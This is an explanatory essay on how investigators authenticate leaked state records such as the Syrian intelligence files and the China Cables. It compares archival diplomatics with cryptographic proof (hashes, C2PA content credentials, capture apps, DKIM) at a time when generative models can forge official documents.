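# Authenticating leaked state documents when generative models can forge them

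## What a leaked state record is and what it means to authenticate one

A leaked state record is a document, photograph, recording or data file that a government body made for its own use and that reached outsiders without permission. Typical examples are military orders, prisoner lists, interrogation reports and diplomatic cables. In *Hacked and Leaked*, a study of such material in international criminal cases, Freeman (2021) distinguishes leaks by insiders with authorised access from hacks by outsiders who break in. People commonly call both leaks, and someone who downloads a file from the internet often cannot tell whether it was leaked or hacked. A set of leaked files obtained together is a cache.

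Authenticating a record means establishing that the body named as its source produced it at the stated time. This has become harder now that generative models, AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, can make passable official documents. Governments accused of crimes can also now dismiss genuine records as AI forgeries.

Leaked caches can be very large. In 2025 the German broadcaster NDR obtained more than 134,000 files from the intelligence services of Bashar al-Assad's fallen government in Syria. A second source supplied more than 33,000 photographs of dead prisoners. NDR shared both with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). According to ICIJ's *Frequently asked questions about the Damascus Dossier investigation*, the partners spent over eight months organising and analysing the documents.

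### Why investigators want the paperwork

A victim's video can show a shelling or a beating, but it seldom shows who ordered it. Lawyers use the term "linkage evidence" for evidence that ties a person far from the scene to the crime. The photographs leaked in 2004 from Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, showed American soldiers torturing detainees. As Freeman recounts, courts convicted eleven low-ranking soldiers, while the prison commander faced administrative action and lost the rank of general. The type of evidence may not explain all of that difference, but the photographs were mainly evidence against the soldiers they showed.

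Internal records can implicate people higher in the chain of command by showing what a commander knew and intended. Freeman notes that they are often the only direct evidence of an organisational "plan or policy", which prosecutors must prove for crimes against humanity. Judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, in 2019 partly because the prosecution had not substantiated a policy of attacking civilians.

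Syria is the fullest example of how such records can serve as evidence. The Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA), an independent group of war-crimes investigators, has collected over 1.2 million internal documents of the Assad government. A 2016 investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site describes how the group smuggled out hundreds of thousands of them and drafted a 400-page legal brief tracing torture and killing to a written policy that Assad had approved. In The World's *Document leak in Syria 'enough to convict Assad of war crimes'* (2016), Stephen Rapp, a former prosecutor at the tribunals for Rwanda and Sierra Leone, described signed orders going down the chain of command and reports of what subordinates had done coming back up. *The Paper Trail of Terror*, by the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC), also uses video, setting government orders beside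 footage of the attacks that followed.

Some of this material has since helped to convict people. CIJA's *Syrian Regime* lists 600 documents that the group supplied for the German trial of Anwar Raslan, head of investigations at a Damascus intelligence branch, some of them bearing his signature. The court in Koblenz convicted him in January 2022. CIJA also supplied 70 documents, including some signed by the heads of two security agencies, for a 2024 trial in Paris, where the court sentenced three senior intelligence officials to life imprisonment in their absence. This is CIJA's account of its own successes, but the Koblenz court wrote in the related case of Eyad al-Gharib that it attached "particular importance" to documents that had come through CIJA.

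### Authentic, reliable, intact

People who argue about leaks often confuse whether a document is genuine with whether its contents are true. A signature on an interrogation report can be evidence against the signatory only if it is genuine, and even a genuine signature does not make the report true.

Suppose a prisoner dies under torture, and a doctor at a military hospital signs a death certificate that gives the cause as cardiac arrest. Syrian hospitals issued such certificates in large numbers, as ICIJ reported in December 2025. The certificate is authentic, because the hospital issued it on the date it bears, but it is not reliable, because the stated cause of death is false. A record also has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was made, so a scan of the certificate would lose its integrity if someone later changed the date.

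An authentic record can be excellent evidence even when what it says is false. ICIJ and its partners examined a sample of hundreds of the photographs and found signs of starvation and physical harm on most of the bodies. Compared with those photographs, a series of death certificates that nearly all give the same natural cause suggests that an office was concealing how people died.

Archivists have long distinguished a record's authenticity from the truth of its contents. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) describes a certificate that a public authority issues by the rules but fills with false information. The certificate is authentic legally and in its form, but historically false. Medieval owners whose deeds had burned, by contrast, sometimes forged replacements with counterfeit seals to record rights they really held.

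Integrity can be in doubt even when a government hands over its own files. *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) describes a Canadian inquiry into the deployment of troops to Somalia, which asked for the message logs of the national defence headquarters. The inquiry found blank entries, missing serial numbers and duplicates. Investigators could not determine whether anyone had tampered with the logs, because the security system was ineffective and there were no system audits.

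### What a leak takes away

Duranti writes that in the ancient world a document was authentic because it was kept in a temple, treasury or archive. People brought forgeries to the records offices to give them that standing. The idea persists in Duranti's 2001 article, which treats an unbroken line of physical custody as the most secure basis for verifying a record over the long term. According to the article, audit trails and similar safeguards help only while the record stays in the system in which officials made or received it. A leaked record has left that system, and usually nobody documented its departure.

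A leaked state record is harder to authenticate than an ordinary one because the office that issued it may refuse to confirm it, or may lie. In 2015, judges at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon excluded two apparent American diplomatic cables that a defence team had offered from the WikiLeaks website. The judges accepted that the cables might be relevant, and might even be authentic, but they had no evidence that the United States had acknowledged them. Courts' rules of admissibility vary, but all courts face the same practical difficulty in getting a leaked record confirmed.

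The next best witness is the person who took the files, who usually has good reason to hide. A military police photographer codenamed Caesar, who smuggled an earlier set of pictures of dead prisoners out of Syria, stayed anonymous for more than a decade, until 2025. ICIJ identifies the source of the newer photographs only as the officer who ran the evidence preservation unit of the Damascus military police between 2020 and 2024. The officer secured a hard drive during the uprising. The data then reached NDR through third parties, and outsiders cannot question them or the officer.

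Copies are also hard to authenticate. In 2004 the American broadcaster CBS ran a story based on memos, apparently by a National Guard commander, that criticised George W. Bush's service as an airman. Critics attacked the memos' typography, formatting and content, and CBS had no originals to support its case. Freeman concludes from the affair that it is often impossible to prove a document authentic with certainty without the original, although many kinds of detail can show that it is not authentic.

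Metadata is the information attached to a file, such as its author, device and date. The titles of the Damascus photographs contain the prisoner's number, the date, the photographer's first name and, in many cases, the security branch that made the arrest. Those details link a picture to the office that produced it. They can also help a vengeful state find the people involved, so sources and journalists often remove metadata before publishing, even though this removes part of the proof that the file is authentic.

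### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and custody

Provenance is the whole history of where a record came from and who has held it, including its years in a ministry's filing cabinet. The chain of custody is the documented part of that history from the moment of collection. It shows who received the item, when they received it, where they stored it and who they passed it to.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces one that looks unrelated. Anyone who recorded the hash on the day a file arrived can check years later whether the file has changed. The hash doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents are true.

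A digital signature links a record to a person or an office. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the record's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. Duranti compares the signature to a seal attached to a record after it is complete. Anyone who steals the private key can sign with it, just as a thief could use a stolen seal.

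To get a trusted timestamp, the holder of a file sends its hash to an independent party, which adds the time and signs the two together. Publishing the hash in a public ledger serves the same purpose. Either method shows that the file existed by that time, but the file may still be a forgery, since a forger can timestamp a fake.

Suppose that in 2014 a defector copies an order dated March 2012, and in 2016 gives the copy to an investigator, who hashes and timestamps it the same day. The hash makes any later change to the copy detectable. It can't show whether the document was forged or altered in the four years before, which is the period most disputes about leaks concern.

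### Four threats, and what generative models change

The crudest threat is a wholly invented record. In November 2026, a memo spread on the social network X in which Homeland Security Investigations, an American law enforcement agency, appeared to warn its staff that their iPhones were recording them. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories ran the image through four detectors, programs that estimate whether AI generated or altered an item (*FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27*, 2026). All four indicated that AI had been used, and one found a hidden mark showing that someone had "made or edited" the image with OpenAI's tools. These results were good reason for suspicion, but a real memo cleaned up with an image tool could carry the same mark, and the Department of Homeland Security had not yet replied to the fact-checkers.

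Models let people produce such inventions faster, more cheaply, in more languages and in far greater numbers. A Russian network known as Storm-1516 has produced more than 190 invented stories since August 2023, using videos with forged documents and false witnesses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft's analysts counted over 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first quarter of 2026. If checking them all exhausts the fact-checkers, few of these need to survive close study.

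The quality of a single forged document is harder to judge. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) reports that recent models can generate entire document images, or modify existing ones, with high visual realism. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several families of publicly available image models and found that they imitated the surface of identity documents but failed to reproduce their structural and forensic features. Models have improved since that January study. Identity cards are also hard to forge because they have many security features, whereas a leaked memo often arrives as a plain scan, which leaves examiners with mostly the surface to check.

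A forger can also alter one item inside a genuine cache. Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2017) named this technique in *Tainted Leaks*, after studying emails stolen from the journalist David Satter. Before the files appeared on the blog of a pro-Russian group, someone had rewritten a report so that Russian anti-corruption campaigners, including Alexei Navalny, seemed to be taking foreign money. The real documents around an altered one make it more believable. Hulcoop and colleagues could expose the changes because Satter gave them the originals. An earlier case, involving the Open Society Foundations, was discovered when another site released some of the same stolen files without the alterations. In 2017, Hulcoop and colleagues reasoned that only a well-resourced operator could sift stolen data in more than a dozen languages and modify it carefully at short notice. Current models can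 do much of that reading and rewriting, so smaller groups can probably now use the technique.

A genuine record can also mislead when someone misrepresents what it is, for example by presenting a draft as an order that was issued, or photographs from one prison as photographs from another. In 2021 a former chief minister in Myanmar confessed on camera to paying Aung San Suu Kyi in gold and cash. Opponents of the junta suspected a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Vazquez Llorente (2024), in *Deepfakes in the Dock*, considers it more likely that the footage was real and the confession forced. Generative models change little about this kind of deception because writing a false caption was already easy, though they can fabricate supporting context.

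Finally, a government can deny a genuine record, as Assad's did with the Caesar photographs, and it doesn't need to forge anything to do so. Generative models make such denials more plausible because people now know that pictures like these can be made to order. The resulting advantage to wrongdoers is called the liar's dividend.

A generative model that can imitate a letterhead still does not give a forger the ministry's private key, a reply already filed in another office, or a dated copy on a server the forger does not control. A large cache, such as the Damascus files or the leaks from China's Xinjiang region, contains many such links to outside records, and it is an open question whether a model could forge them all consistently.

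Specialists in diplomatics, the study of the form, making and transmission of documents, look for those ties in the record itself and in its place among other records. Advocates of cryptographic proof prefer signatures, which a forger cannot produce without the right key, and timestamps, which a forger cannot backdate. Others trust web archives, which hold dated copies of web pages and are kept by someone other than the pages' owner. Open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material, compare what an image shows with satellite pictures, buildings and terrain. Vazquez Llorente and others consider false denial the larger danger because it can discredit genuine evidence even when nothing has been forged.

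## The case for judging a record by its form and its place in a file

People forged official documents long before computers, and historians learned to detect the forgeries. Archivists and historians who trust the traditional methods argue that a forger has to reproduce an office's habits as well as the look of its documents. These habits include how the office numbers its letters, which titles it uses, which desks receive copies and how it refers to earlier correspondence. A forger who gets the letterhead right can still get these details wrong, and someone who knows the office well has a good chance of noticing.

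The most famous early case is the Donation of Constantine, a decree by which the fourth-century Roman emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over Rome and the western empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a fake, because its Latin was wrong for Constantine's time and it listed "satraps", a Persian title, among the emperor's officials. He also reasoned that popes who ruled Rome would have struck coins, and nobody had found any. Historians now date the text to the eighth century. Kastenhofer (2015), in *The logic of archival authenticity*, concludes from forgeries like this one, which people believed for centuries, that no amount of evidence can prove a record authentic once and for all.

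Valla had attacked a single document, but Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, worked out a general method. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch had cast doubt on many of the oldest charters in Benedictine monasteries. Mabillon answered in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, the book from which diplomatics takes its name. It compared many charters and described how writing materials, scripts, wording, dates, seals and signatures had varied between periods and royal offices. Mabillon insisted on judging a charter by all these features together. Scholars could therefore use his method to defend a genuine document that had one odd feature, as well as to expose a false one, and Papebroch conceded the argument.

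Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, applied diplomatics to modern records. Since the late 1990s she has extended it to digital records through InterPARES, an international research project on how to keep electronic records trustworthy.

### Taking a document apart

A disputed Chinese document shows how the analysis works. In January 2018 the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, published what appeared to be a top-secret decision of the General Office of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The document offered North Korea more aid and military support if it stopped testing nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry called it fake. SinoInsider's *Elite Politics Watch* (2018), a bulletin from a consultancy on Chinese politics, then listed nine reasons to doubt that the document was authentic.

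An examiner usually starts with external features, which are visible without reading the text: the medium, the script or typeface, the layout, the seals and the stamps. In *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?* (2022), Duranti gives an example from the medieval papacy. White, almost transparent parchment probably meant a privilege, while yellowish parchment suggested an executive order. In a modern case, SinoInsider noted that the North Korea document lacked the barcode that Chinese official documents must carry, and that its serial number began with "No.", which the standard layout omits. The missing barcode is weaker evidence than it looks, since a leaker might remove anything that could identify a particular copy.

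Internal features are those of the text, such as set formulas, titles, dates, signatures and turns of phrase. SinoInsider found a wrong character in the verb "to oppose", which it thought senior aides would not get wrong. It also found a phrase about Party leadership that had never appeared in a public document. Wording matters a great deal in Chinese records. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022), a study of files hacked from police computers, describes how officials at every level repeat politically binding stock phrases from their superiors' speeches.

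The examiner then considers the people involved and the procedure they should have followed. Suppose a minister orders a prison governor to move some detainees. An aide drafts the order and a secretary emails it. In Duranti's terms, the minister is the author, the aide is the writer, the governor is the addressee, and the secretary, whose account sent the message, is the originator. The creator is the body whose files hold the record, which for the governor's copy is the prison. Each person should have held the right post on the right day, and the author should have had the power to give the order. The dates on which people made, sent, received and filed the order should also form a sensible sequence.

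The North Korea document looks suspect by this test. In it, the General Office gave instructions to the Party's International Liaison Department, a body of equal rank that, according to SinoInsider, the office had no authority to direct. The document also assigned work to the foreign and commerce ministries but left both off the list of recipients.

Finally, a record has an archival bond, which is its link to the other records made in the course of the same business. An arrest order should have an entry in a register, and probably a report from the officers who carried it out. The cover of the North Korea document, dated 15 September, gave its number as the General Office's 94th document of 2017, but an unclassified document that the same office issued four days later was number 55. A forger who had never seen the register could easily have produced this mismatch. However, an office might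 number its secret papers separately, which would explain the gap.

SinoInsider did not go so far as to call the document a forgery. Some of its other points were about plausibility, such as the argument that missiles able to reach Japan hardly count as "defensive". Officials often write implausible things, so those points are weaker. The procedural errors are the strongest evidence against the document, because a cropped scan or a second set of numbers would not explain them.

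### Two forgeries and what gave them away

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Western intelligence services obtained letters that seemed to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Saddam Hussein's government. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council in March 2003 that the letters were not authentic. Anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could have spotted the problem with one letter, which was dated October 2000 but carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

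An external feature, the typography, discredited the memos about George W. Bush's military service that CBS broadcast in 2004. The memos were dated 1972 and 1973, but critics noticed that the letters were proportionally spaced, as in print, and that retyping a memo in Microsoft Word with its default settings produced an almost identical page. A typewriter expert who advised CBS's review panel concluded that someone had made the memos on a computer. One memo, dated August 1973, also described pressure from a colonel who had retired the year before. Even so, the panel declined to say with absolute certainty that the memos were forgeries.

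Both forgers made mistakes that a careful person with a search engine could avoid today. The typeface test is also much less useful for recent records, because ministries and forgers now use the same word processors.

Checking a document's form cannot expose a forger who works inside the issuing office. Kastenhofer describes "chancery forgeries", which medieval clerks wrote in the same office that produced the real charters. Their form is correct in every respect, so historians can expose them only if the office left some account of how or why it made them. A security service that wanted to discredit its critics with a false leak could produce the same kind of forgery, because it has its own templates, stamps and registers.

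A record's place in a file can also mislead. In 2011 the US National Archives discovered that someone had changed the date on a pardon by Abraham Lincoln from 1864 to 1865, which made it look like one of Lincoln's last acts as president. The archives had put the pardon on display. Kastenhofer points out that people extend their trust in an archive to everything in it, although archivists seldom test each item. An archivist noticed that the 5 on the pardon was darker than the other digits, but a changed digit in a leaked PDF might leave no visible trace.

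### When there is no original

Mabillon could examine a charter as a physical object, but a digital record has no equivalent. Duranti explains that a computer stores a record's text, layout and attachments separately and assembles them each time someone opens it, so every viewing produces a copy. An archivist could usually judge a paper record on its face, but the authenticity of a digital record is "always an inference" from things outside it, such as metadata about who made and handled the record, the logs of the system that held it, and the rules on who could use that system. If the rules allow only one clerk into a database and the logs show that nobody else entered, the inference is fairly strong.

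A leaked copy usually lacks most of this. Duranti points out that a PDF copies only what a person can see, so any metadata in the source file is lost. Investigators must then rely on the signs of form and procedure that survive in the text.

They also have to distinguish two meanings of "authentic". Diplomatics examines whether a document's form fits the author, time and place it claims. Archival science traditionally examined whether an office had used the document in its ordinary business, and on that view even a forgery is an authentic record of the office that relied on it. For example, nobody in Niger's government had written the uranium letters, but they were a real part of the files of the intelligence services that received them. Someone who leaked such a file would be leaking a genuine file that contained a false letter. Digital storage adds another problem, according to Duranti,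 because a computer keeps a record's parts separately, so the document can change while its links to other records stay intact. InterPARES therefore went back to examining each digital record's own identity and integrity, instead of relying on its context alone.

### One leak with formal features and one without

In November 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, a handful of leaked documents about the camps in Xinjiang where China was detaining Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and other minorities. The main document is a nine-page "telegram" on how to run the camps. According to ICIJ, it is marked "secret", the middle of China's three classification levels, and carries the name of Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official. It came from the Party commission in charge of security in Xinjiang, which would be the right body to issue such orders. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives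 its designation as "New Secret 5656".

James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents at an American intelligence contractor, told ICIJ that the documents "adhere 100% to all of the classified document templates that I've ever seen". ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* reports that two people who had seen Zhu's signature before were certain it was his. China's government called the documents a fabrication.

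Published descriptions of the telegram differ in small details, and diplomatic analysis depends on such details. ICIJ's main article dates the telegram to November 2017, while ICIJ's *Xinjiang's architect of mass detention Zhu Hailun* calls it undated and says only that it was created in 2017. That profile also mentions a line at the top of the telegram stating that Zhu had signed and approved it, but places the handwritten signature on separate bulletins from the same year. If that is right, the two people who recognised the handwriting were vouching more directly for the bulletins than for the telegram.

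The set also included a court's sentencing document, which could be checked against outside sources. Radio Free Asia's *Court Employees Confirm Case of Jailed Uyghur Detailed in China Cables* reported that staff at the court had confirmed the case. The broadcaster took this as proof that the documents were real. The confirmation supports the court record, which was the only unclassified item in the leak, but it is much weaker evidence for the secret documents.

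Days after the China Cables appeared, Asiye Abdulaheb, the exile who had leaked them, passed on a different kind of file from the same source. The Karakax List, a 137-page PDF of a spreadsheet, records why officials in one Xinjiang county had sent 311 people to the camps and whether they should be released. It has no stamp, signature, date of issue or named author. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Ideological Transformation* (2020) inferred which local offices had compiled it from phrases such as "neighborhood office opinion".

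Adrian Zenz, a researcher on Xinjiang at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, therefore had to test the List's contents. He confirmed the identities of 337 people in it from other sources: a collection of local government files, a leaked database from a Chinese surveillance company, and spreadsheets on government websites (Zenz 2020, *The Karakax List*). He also matched the camps to construction notices and satellite images. He compared the List's vocabulary with the telegram's and found that both divide the camps into the same three identically named security levels.

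The matched identities are the strongest part of this evidence, since an outsider inventing a list would struggle to fill it with real residents of the right county. But they show only that the people exist, and a forger could pass the same test by taking real names from a database and inventing the reasons for detention. The shared vocabulary is weaker support than it first appears, because both documents came from one source through one intermediary. Zenz says the List had left Xinjiang before late June 2019, months before ICIJ published the telegram. If so, a forger could not have copied the terms from the published version, but readers have to take his word for the date.

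Other links helped Zenz to date the List. A separate file showed a 24-year-old woman on a waitressing course in the spring of 2019, and the List gives her job as waitress. Many others on such courses appear in the List under their old occupations. Zenz supposes that officials wrote the rows at different times, which is plausible and works well for dating. These comparisons are less useful as evidence of authenticity, because his explanation is consistent with both matches and mismatches.

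The two Chinese cases also show how differently experts can treat errors. SinoInsider counted a single wrong character against the North Korea document. Zenz argued that the List's cells, cut off by a clumsy conversion to PDF, made it more likely to be authentic, because a forger would have tried to make it look neater. He also took its inconsistent place names as a sign that many local Uyghur staff had typed them in, each turning Uyghur sounds into Chinese characters in their own way.

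Both arguments can be right, because one concerns the Party's most senior secretariat and the other concerns neighbourhood offices. An error helps an examiner judge a document only if the examiner knows how carefully the issuing office normally works. Zenz's argument about the cut-off cells also gets weaker each time someone publishes it, since a forger can add untidiness on purpose.

### What a model can copy and what it has to guess

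A generative model can learn any habit of an office that appears in enough published examples. For Chinese documents, that includes the official layout, stock phrases, and the names and titles of office-holders. Rules for secret documents are sometimes also public. In 2005 the U.S. State Department had a handbook that explained how to mark classified telegrams, and a university library's web archive still holds it. A model with access to such material should get the tone and format right most of the time, and could avoid naming a minister who had left office eleven years earlier, so tests of surface form will mainly catch careless forgers.

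A generative model cannot learn unpublished details, such as the next number in a secret register, the list of desks that receive a certain kind of order, the name of the deputy who signed while the director was away, or an abbreviation that one department adopted last month. It can only guess these details or leave them out, and a memo with no number, no recipients and no reference to earlier papers gives an examiner little reason to believe it.

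But investigators often don't know these details either. The Karakax List repeatedly uses the phrase "three circles and six diagrams collision analysis", apparently a method of sorting data about detainees' families and contacts. The Uyghur Human Rights Project thought the term was new and called for further scrutiny. SinoInsider had treated an unfamiliar phrase as grounds for suspicion. An unknown term could be real office jargon or an invention, and investigators can't tell which from the document alone.

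A leaked document tends to become easier to check over time, because a forger can't change its numbers, names or jargon once it is out. If another file from the same office surfaces later, or the government falls and people can open its registers, investigators can compare those details with the new records. A detail that looked odd until an unconnected source confirmed it is much better evidence than a perfect letterhead. This is the strongest part of the archivists' case, but confirmation may take years, which is too long for an investigator with a hearing next month.

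The advantage also shrinks if the forger already has internal documents. Someone with a few hundred genuine memos could give them to a model as examples, and earlier leaks have put much similar material online. In discussing the much larger Xinjiang Police Files, Zenz acknowledges that a hostile party could build false evidence from what is already public and leak it to discredit research on the subject. A forger with recent files from inside the office would produce even more convincing fakes.

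Investigators often turn to experts who have seen templates that forgers have not. This works only as long as the templates stay secret, so outsiders can't easily check the expert's judgement. Mulvenon compared the China Cables with documents that readers cannot see, and ICIJ also cited several intelligence sources whom it could not name. Mulvenon may well be right, but his employer works for American government agencies, as a sceptic in Beijing will point out. One partial remedy would be a blind test, in which an examiner sorts a mixture of genuine documents and good forgeries and publishes the error rate without revealing the templates.

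Archivists must now also handle genuine records that offices make with AI. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, describes InterPARES research on "paradata", which is information about the tools and procedures behind a record and the people who used them. For a report that a ministry drafted with a model, paradata could include the model's version, its logs and the policy under which staff used it. The AI system would not count as the report's author, because under existing law it cannot be responsible for its own actions.

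As more officials draft with generative models, machine-written prose in a leaked memo will become a weaker sign of forgery. Good records of the drafting process (paradata) could show how the ministry produced the memo. But the ministry would hold those records, and a leaker who copied only the memo would leave them behind.

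## The case for cryptographic proof of origin

Archivists concede that someone with enough genuine documents can forge another. Advocates of cryptographic proof therefore argue that people should digitally sign a record when they make it, so that readers can later check the signature instead of studying the typeface. A forger can't produce that signature without the private key.

Signing needs a willing signer, though, so it is much more useful to a photographer who wants courts to believe pictures of a protest than to someone investigating a leak. A security service has no wish to help outsiders prove what is in its files. Email is the main exception, because mail servers sign outgoing messages to combat spam, and anyone who steals a message usually gets the signature with it.

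### How content credentials work

Content credentials are signed provenance metadata attached to a media file. In 2021, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard for these credentials.

Suppose a woman films police beating a protester, using a phone that supports the standard. The camera program first collects "assertions", which are statements about the file, such as the type of device and the time. Two assertions are required, according to a white paper by C2PA (2025). One lists what someone did to the file, such as creating or editing it, and the other contains the file's hash. The program lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the program usually embeds in the video file.

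On its own, the signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the file. A certificate connects that key to a name. It is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that the key belongs to, say, a particular maker's camera program. A higher authority may vouch for the first, and the chain has to end at an authority on a trust list that C2PA maintains. Web browsers check websites in much the same way.

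The phone can also get a trusted timestamp. If it is offline at the time, someone can add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired. The manifest can also include evidence that the authority had not revoked the certificate.

A verifier is a program or website that checks all this. It recomputes the video's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and follows the chain of certificates up to the trust list. Finally, it uses the timestamp and revocation record to determine whether the certificate was valid when the phone signed.

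C2PA's explainer describes a similar case, in which a rights group passes on footage after removing details about the person who filmed it. The group's editing program signs a new manifest, which records that something was removed and lists the original video as an "ingredient". A court that receives only the edited version can check the new signature directly. But it can't check the original's hash without the original file, so it has to rely on the editing program's record that the original passed that check.

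### What a valid result proves, and two failures

A valid result shows that a program with a certified key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses "authenticity" for facts that a verifier can confirm nobody has tampered with, though investigators would call much of that "integrity".

The credential on the protest video therefore can't rule out that the beating was staged, or that the phone was filming a screen playing a generated video. Sony's signing cameras record depth information to make the second trick harder, but most devices don't.

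Even the narrower guarantee, that a certified camera took the picture, has failed at least twice. In September 2025, weeks after Nikon introduced content credentials on its Z6III camera, a photographer showed that the camera could sign an image it had not captured. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. Revoking them was right, but it also removed the proof of origin from genuine photographs. A timestamp from before the revocation doesn't restore that proof, because the camera already had the flaw when it signed them.

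The second failure involved Google's Pixel camera app, which had the highest security rating in C2PA's testing programme. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, presented an AI-generated image that a verifier accepted as an unedited photograph from the app. Buchanan also points out that governments are among those best able to compromise a device. This matters a great deal for human rights evidence, where the most likely forger may be a state. A valid credential is still decent evidence that an image is not the work of a casual faker, who would rarely go to this trouble.

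### Secure capture apps and a trial in Congo

Rights groups were building tools of this kind before C2PA existed. The International Bar Association launched eyeWitness to Atrocities, a camera app for documenting crimes, in 2015. The app records the time, the location and nearby phone and wireless networks, and computes a hash of each picture. When the user submits the material, the organisation stores a copy on its own server and documents who handles it. The user can stay anonymous, and the organisation's staff can explain the system to a court.

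ProofMode, which the developers' collective Guardian Project created with the human rights group WITNESS, leaves the material with the user. It writes the hash and sensor readings for each picture into a separate bundle and signs them with a key on the phone. The user decides whether to share the bundle, and with whom. Later versions also support content credentials. ProofMode users don't have to trust an institution, but they may have to explain to a judge where a file has been, whereas an institution can vouch for the custody of an eyeWitness picture from early on.

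Prosecutors first used photographs from the eyeWitness app in court in 2018, in the eastern Congolese city of Bukavu. A military tribunal convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity for attacks on two villages in 2012 and sentenced them to life imprisonment. The app was released three years after the attacks, so the photographs could show only what remained. The app could help show when and where investigators took the photographs and that nobody had altered them, but linking the damage to the two commanders required other evidence.

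### Why leaked records rarely carry this proof

A leaker could photograph a secret order with one of these apps. The photo would be good proof that the paper, or a screen displaying it, was in front of the phone at that moment. It would also help date the copy, which is useful if the government later claims that someone forged the order after that date. But the signature would be the leaker's, and the paper itself could still be a forgery.

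An investigator wants a leaked document to carry the state's own digital signature. Some governments do sign electronic documents, to stop their staff from acting on forged orders, and the PDF format has supported such signatures for more than two decades. If a signed order leaks as the original file and outsiders can get the certificate, they can verify the signature just as the ministry could. Few well-known leaks have met both conditions. The Karakax List, a spreadsheet of Xinjiang detainees, reached researchers as a PDF with no signature or stamp.

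Credentials also get lost when files are shared. Messaging apps and social networks often compress pictures and discard the metadata, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's credentials. C2PA addresses this by storing a copy of the manifest online and finding it through a watermark or by matching the picture's content. That could work for a news photograph, but for a leaked file it would put a copy of the provenance data on someone else's server.

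Provenance data can be dangerous to a source. A time, a location and a device model could be enough for a security service to identify who was in the room. Even if it contains no name, a certificate that a device reuses could show that the same phone took several pictures, so tracing one picture to the source would expose the rest. Removing the metadata also removes the proof, and redaction still depends on a trusted intermediary who receives the full version first.

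WITNESS, which co-chairs the C2PA task force on threats and harms, has worked for years on the conflict between provenance and anonymity. Its guide *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI* lists a report on 14 dilemmas that would arise if cameras verified media at the moment of capture. The group has argued that provenance systems should record how media was made without requiring the maker's identity. It also warns that much online content will never have traceable provenance, which raises problems of fairness. If judges or platforms come to expect credentials, they may disbelieve people who have old phones or good reasons to stay anonymous.

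C2PA has accepted part of this. Its core standard does not require a creator's identity, and C2PA says people should not assume that a file is untrustworthy because it lacks credentials. But it still answers "Maybe" when asked whether they should distrust such files. Investigators of leaks should be firmer that a missing credential is not a reason for distrust, because genuine leaked records normally lack one.

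Wider adoption will do little to change this. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon have put content credentials in some cameras, and Google has put them in its Pixel phones. Apple had no equivalent for the iPhone in August 2026, according to Buchanan. Libraries and archives are still experimenting, as Murray and Sternfeld (2026) describe in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of generative models in a form that software can detect. A 2025 California law requires large platforms to show users available provenance data from January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028. These laws could make signed eyewitness footage much more common, but neither requires an interior ministry to sign its prisoner lists.

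### DKIM, the signature that leaves with the email

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets a receiving mail server check that a message came from the domain it names. The sending server hashes the message body, normally including any attachments, and signs the hash together with selected headers. The signed headers must include the "From" line and usually include the recipient, subject and date. The server adds the signature to the message, along with the domain's name and a label identifying the key it used. The domain publishes the matching public key in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory of addresses.

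Suppose a cache contains an email from a deputy interior minister to a provincial governor, with an order attached as a PDF. An investigator needs the email in its original form with all its headers, because a printout loses the signature. Software reads the domain and key label, fetches the public key, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the ministry's server almost certainly sent this text with this attachment. If the ministry has since replaced its key, the investigator must find a copy of the old one and show that it belonged to the ministry.

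The best-known test involved emails from an election campaign rather than a government, but the method is the same. In October 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In one, Donna Brazile, a senior Democratic Party official, appeared to give the campaign a question before a televised event. She suggested that someone had doctored the emails. Robert Graham, a security researcher, checked the message and found a valid signature from the campaign's domain.

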